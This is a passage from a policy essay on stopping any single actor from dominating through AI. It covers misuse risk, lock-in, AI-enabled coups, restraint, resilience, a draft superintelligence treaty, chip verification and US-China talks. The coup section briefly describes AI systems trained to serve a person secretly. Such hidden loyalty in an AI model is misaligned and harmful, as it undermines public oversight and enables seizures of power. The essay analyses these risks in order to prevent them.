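| Five, with half of each one's risk from a common cause | 26% |
| Five, each with a 30% chance of stopping another's catastrophe | 11% |
| Five, each with a 40% chance of stopping another's catastrophe | 6% |

With good shared defences, five actors can be safer than one. But this depends on the offence-defence balance, and the flaw that let an attack begin might also disable the defenders' systems. Shared defences also require actors to warn one another, which rivals preparing sabotage might not do.

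The risk also depends on who the actors are. Suppose four of the five have a yearly risk of 0.25 per cent and the fifth has a risk of 4 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent and the ten-year risk about 40 per cent. Stopping the careless actor would reduce the ten-year risk to 9.5 per cent, while stopping one of the careful ones would barely change it.

The risk of misuse may depend more on how many people can use a dangerous system than on how many developers there are. A single dominant company that sold virology tools to anyone could be more dangerous than five companies that checked their customers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can withdraw them or enforce the model's safeguards. Preventing dominance by making frontier models widely available therefore adds more to the risk of misuse than preventing it with a few well-guarded projects.

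### The case for a single authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three who modelled the race, later gave the best-known argument for an authority able to stop dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but a future one might be a technology that almost inevitably destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Some people would use one, so deterring states would not be enough.

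Bostrom argued that protecting such a world would take two abilities. Police would have to be able to stop almost any individual or small group from acting, which would probably require constant surveillance. Some form of global governance would have to stop states from using or spreading the technology. He accepted that the same powers could support a despotic regime.

A dominant AI power might be able to do both jobs, but an international body with authority over only a few technologies might be able to as well. Bostrom's argument therefore supports dominance only if rival states cannot cooperate well enough to do these jobs themselves.

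Suppose a single authority faces a 9.6 per cent risk of misuse over ten years and an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. The chance of at least one of these is about 19 per cent, which is lower than the 39.5 per cent risk of misuse with five undefended actors but higher than the 11 per cent risk with five that protect one another moderately well. This rough comparison leaves out the risks of war and racing, which would make the world of five look worse, and gives no extra weight to a permanent tyranny, which would make the single authority look worse.

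### Permanent rule and coups from within

Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, officials changed sides, people rebelled or foreign armies invaded. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. A regime could store an exact record of its aims and have AI systems carry them out. Those systems would not grow old, and the regime could compare copies to correct any drift from those aims. According to the paper, such a regime could last for millions of years if no outside power could overthrow it.

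A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.01 per cent, the average would be 10,000 years. This is a theoretical argument, and a regime run by AI could still fall because its systems malfunctioned or its rulers quarrelled. But the possibility of such a long tyranny is why some people would accept a considerable risk of war to prevent dominance. It is also a reason to value independent countries, which can shelter exiles, show that people can live differently and resist a tyranny that tries to expand.

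The tyrant need not be a foreign government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI could do that work instead. The three researchers describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
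- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone trains a widely used system to serve them secretly, and it later goes into the army or government.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

Keeping foreign rivals strong does little to stop any of these, but it can limit how far a tyranny spreads. Suppose each of three equally strong powers has an independent 10 per cent chance of a successful coup. The chance of at least one coup is 27 per cent, but the chance that all three fall is only 0.1 per cent. If a single power with the same risk dominated the world, the chance of one faction ruling everyone would be 10 per cent. A world of several powers is therefore more likely to contain a tyranny but much less likely to have no free countries left. The advantage shrinks if the state that falls has a large enough lead to conquer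 the others.

Some ways of preventing foreign dominance would also make a coup at home easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to build superintelligence would have to do so quickly and secretly, so the public would have no say. They also argue that the people who controlled it would gain more power than democratic checks could contain. Merging the leading companies into one national project would add to this danger.

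Competition between companies offers some protection, because a conspirator in one company would face systems of similar strength in the others. It would help less if one company began improving its AI much faster than the rest and kept its best models to itself. That company's staff might then be the only people able to notice a plot. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. The proposal concerns AI safety in general, but such evaluators could also check who gives orders to the most capable models and whether anyone has trained them to keep secrets. They would need to report to more than one authority, since a government that received their reports could be planning to misuse the models.

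## Restraint, resilience and agreement as other ways to prevent dominance

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI has alternatives to attacking the rival's project or cutting off its chips. The leader could bind itself not to abuse its lead. Each side could make its own country harder to dominate, or the two could negotiate limits on what either may build.

### Restraint by the leader

A leader worried about a preventive attack could try to convince its rivals that it would not crush them even if it could. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The leader would give up some freedom of action, while rivals would only have to refrain from attacking. The leader would do this out of self-interest, since a war with a near-equal would cause it severe harm even if it won. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes shaped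 its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

A leader's promise of restraint faces a commitment problem, because the leader would have to keep it after becoming too strong to punish. Penalties that look large today might seem trivial beside the gains from dominance. Intentions can also change, because new officials take over and current ones may want more once they can have it.

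For this reason, a rival learns little from a show of goodwill, even one that requires a large sacrifice. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals, and a preventive attack would make it lose 20. If it can prevent the attack by giving up 10 as a show of goodwill, it will do so and end up with 90. A peaceful government would make the same sacrifice, so the rival learns nothing from it. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word works better, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large, especially if nobody is left who can hold the country to account.

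Real rivals would be less certain than this, which makes restraint easier to demonstrate. Suppose a state would attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being crushed. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it first, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use its power to crush others. Multiplying these gives a 29 per cent chance of being crushed, so the state attacks. If American measures cut the last figure to 35 per cent, the total falls to 17 per cent and the state waits. The reassurance also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

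Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, each of them weak:

- **Rules for AI systems.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But training does not reliably make models obey such documents, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo it.
- **Oversight of force.** Congress could demand a say before any first strike or covert action. The wording would need care. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might meet neither condition.
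- **Chips held abroad.** The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Weapons that cannot strike first.** Designers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. Both sides would have reason to trick the sensors, so a simpler lock that disables a missile over certain territory might be more trustworthy.

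Holding chips abroad is the most promising of these in principle, because the penalty does not depend on anyone's opinion of the United States and can grow with the number of chips. A powerful enough country might take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

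In the accounting rule, restraint mainly lowers W by making a preventive attack less likely, and it may lower H if the promises hold. It does not stop anyone from gaining a lead. It would also do little against a faction that seized the government, since the faction would not feel bound by the previous government's promises.

### Resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would watch Chinese progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience. The United States would disperse and defend its data centres, strengthen its cybersecurity and infrastructure, and prepare to operate through disruption. It would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

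The AGI Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller is similar. Besides protecting the AI industry, it would develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Its aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Resilience requires the least cooperation from rivals, because a country can protect itself without their consent. It is also useful even if war never comes. RAND suggests that countries and companies that handle AI accidents well may gain an advantage. Private companies bear most of the cost. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that companies may resist spare capacity and dispersed sites, which make them less efficient, unless they see the need.

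Protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM, which relies on rivals being able to sabotage them. Mueller argues that a state cannot maximise both protection, which deters attack, and vulnerability, which reassures rivals.

The accounting rule shows when each policy is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposed data centres let rivals cut the chance of dominance by 20 percentage points but add 3 points of risk from sabotage and war, while hardened data centres let rivals cut it by only 10 points but add 1 point of risk.

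| How much more dangerous dominance is (H − M) | Net reduction in risk, exposed | Net reduction in risk, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | −1 point | 0 |
| 20 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| 40 points | 5 points | 3 points |

Hardening data centres is the better choice for someone who thinks dominance is only slightly more dangerous than rivalry, but someone who thinks it is far more dangerous should prefer leaving them exposed, if the threat of sabotage works as well as this example assumes.

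A government can avoid part of the conflict by protecting the things a dominant power would threaten, such as its nuclear forces, power grid and public health system, without shielding the data centres that might produce dominance. This makes a lead in AI less useful for coercion and leaves rivals able to interfere with a dangerous project. The approach could still fail if an AI leader found new methods of attack faster than others could build defences.

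### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for an agreement to prevent dominance is the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch presented it to a United Nations commission in June, when only the United States had the bomb. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The United States would destroy its weapons once the system was working, and no great power could veto punishment for violations.

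The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out controls, and it refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Each side had good reason to distrust the other's timetable. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had to rely on a promise when it disarmed under the Soviet plan. Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer could have succeeded. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which suggests that changing the veto terms would not have been enough.

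An AI agreement would face the same timing problem if one country already had a dominant system. It would be easier to negotiate before anyone has a decisive weapon to give up, but governments may then doubt that they need an agreement.

### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty for a halt that might last decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

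- Above 10^24 operations, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train freely.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the ceiling. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where they could still run existing models.

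The treaty would require the United States to give up its lead and China to give up trying to overtake it. Both countries would comply only if they feared superintelligence more than they wanted it. Scher and colleagues admit that this political will does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps towards transparency.

The proposed treaty would also restrict research. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. A treaty that limited chips but not research would therefore soon stop working. But limits on research are much harder to enforce, and they would give governments new powers over scientists.

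As a last resort, the draft would allow states to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A state would need credible evidence and would have to say publicly what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence.

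### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for and what researchers are working on. Current methods are weaker for the second task than for the first, and weakest for the third.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and only a few companies make their chips. Small clusters are easier to hide. The time a secret project needs is the number of operations in the training run divided by the combined speed of its chips, assuming each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

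| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | About 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 50,000 | 11 hours | 15 months |

A country with a million chips could hide 50,000 of them even if inspectors accounted for 95 per cent. That level of inspection might be tolerable under a treaty that banned only training runs of 10^27 operations, because a run that large would take more than a year on the hidden chips and might be caught. It would be useless under the draft treaty's limit. Satellite images alone cannot account for the missing chips, as the wide range of Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger shows.

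Once inspectors have found the chips, they can make training on them difficult. Slow cables between chips would help, because training a large model requires much faster connections than running one does. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Chips that securely report their own use would be less intrusive but need more development.

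It is harder to tell what a running model is doing. This seemed less urgent to the treaty's drafters in 2025 because existing models did not obviously speed up AI research much. Developers now use their models to speed up that research, so a data centre that trains nothing could still contribute to intelligence recursion, and each year of delay makes this part of the treaty harder to enforce.

Ideas are the hardest thing to monitor. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblower protection and the small number of experts, perhaps 5,000 at the leading companies. This might expose a large secret project, but a few people working on a new method could escape notice.

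Another weakness of the draft is that surprise inspections need the consensus of the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Unless the rules excluded the suspect from the vote, either country could block an inspection of itself, leaving the other to rely on its own spies. The Soviet Union wanted to keep a similar veto in 1946.

### Why arms control fits AI badly

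The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so such access would reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

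In the same volume, Brundage is more hopeful. He suggests that inspectors could, without seeing everything, account for enough of a country's computing power to leave an acceptably small unexplained remainder. The draft treaty also avoids part of the objection by limiting all large training runs, military and civilian. But this means giving up many peaceful uses, and inspectors would still be inside sensitive buildings.

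Vaynman and Volpe would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that kept military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. They point out that policy has created such differences before. Long-range missiles and space rockets at first had similar launch arrangements, but by the 1970s missiles sat in buried silos while space rockets stood above ground. Members would comply because visible weapons deter better and because outsiders would need to follow the rules to buy advanced technology.

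Their proposal could reduce suspicion about ordinary weapons. It is much less useful for preventing dominance, because they say it works only if cheating brings a small, short-lived advantage and reaching AGI first does not let a state eliminate its adversaries. Dominance is unlikely under those conditions anyway.

### Sharing control of chips

Shared control would give each side a way to stop the other without bombing it. Scher and colleagues mention three options: switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, and moving important data centres to third countries.

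A reliable switch would remove the main objection to MAIM. It would badly damage an AI project without killing anyone, so a threat to use it would be more believable than a threat to fire missiles. The leader in AI would accept such a switch only in return for the same power over its rival, or to end a serious danger of attack.

The switch also creates new risks. A government might use it in a quarrel over Taiwan, or a hacker might trigger it. If hospitals and banks depended on the same chips, shutting the chips down could still kill people. Temporary shutdowns would be safer than permanent ones because the parties could reverse a mistake. A switch also would not help against chips the other side did not know about.

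### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between Washington and Beijing have begun with much smaller matters. The two countries held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, but had made no major breakthroughs.

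The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese version said "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the White House's name for the talks does not show that the governments agreed to discuss limits on superintelligence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish basic guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They disagreed about international AI governance (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military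 decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The incident channel is the most useful result so far because it gives officials somewhere to call after an accidental intrusion. It lowers the risk of war but doesn't limit what either country builds.

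Chinese scholars who take part in unofficial talks with Americans want to go further, though carefully. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian warns that governments may mistake technical failures for hostile acts, and proposes joint work on safety testing. Sun Chenghao thinks distrust and the difficulty of verification will prevent much openness about nuclear forces soon, and would start with less sensitive subjects. Qi Haotian doesn't expect either country to make concessions on military AI alone, and fears that they could "win the race but lose security". Qi also suggests that both countries promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

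These essays show that some Chinese experts share American worries about accidents and nuclear stability, but they are weaker evidence of which agreements Beijing would sign. Xiao also asks Washington to stop treating all of AI as a contest, which is hard to reconcile with American chip controls. The United States tightened those controls just before the Shenzhen meeting.

### What middle powers could do

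Countries that cannot build frontier AI have the most to fear from dominance, since few of them have nuclear weapons. Some of them supply things the leading countries need, such as chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and memory chips from South Korea. Together, these suppliers could make inspections a condition of selling to both the United States and China. So far, though, the Netherlands has used its position to support American export controls on China. Both it and South Korea rely on American military protection, so they would find it hard to put the same pressure on the United States.

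Middle powers could also host chips that the leaders pledge as security, or provide inspectors both sides trust. A host would need to be able to resist pressure from the chips' owner, and would become a target in a war, as the Gulf states did when Iran struck their data centres.

Smaller countries can prepare agreements before the great powers want them. From 1958, Ireland campaigned at the United Nations for a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, which became the Non-Proliferation Treaty a decade later. Sweden led technical work on detecting nuclear tests from the 1970s, long before states agreed on a complete test ban. Similar work on AI inspections would save time if an accident made the United States and China willing to negotiate.

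Their influence over the result might still be small. Under the draft treaty, other members can recommend amendments, but only the executive council can approve them. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would openly give its members better terms than it gives outsiders. Either arrangement could replace dominance by one power with joint dominance by two or a few.

### Whether agreement can do without force

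Many arms treaties contain no threat of attack. If one side cheats, the other leaves and builds the forbidden weapons too. This is enough only if the victim has time to catch up. Suppose others need D months to detect a violation and R months to restore the balance, while the cheat needs B months to turn its violation into dominance. Leaving the treaty is a sufficient answer if

D + R < B.

If it takes three months to detect cheating, nine to catch up and 24 for the cheater to become dominant, nobody needs to threaten force. If intelligence recursion cut the 24 months to six, the others couldn't catch up in time and would need a faster response, such as a shutdown switch or an attack.

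The draft treaty assumes this dangerous kind of breakout, and Scher and colleagues say that deterrence is central to the treaty. Force under a treaty would still differ from force under MAIM because, as Brundage argues, it would respond to the breach of a known rule, usually after inspections and sanctions. That should make attacks on harmless projects rarer.

But a treaty does not make it safer to attack a nuclear power. The United States and China would each have promised not to retaliate for a justified strike, but whichever was struck would have to keep that promise just after losing its most valuable laboratories. The threat of a strike is believable against a small country that breaks the rules, but compliance between the two largest powers would depend mainly on both continuing to fear superintelligence.

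Agreements on crisis calls and human control of weapons therefore do not need to be backed by force, but a ban on superintelligence probably does, at least until shared control of chips works. Resilience would also help, because the longer nuclear deterrents and strong defences can hold out against a party that cheats, the more time the other parties have to respond without attacking.
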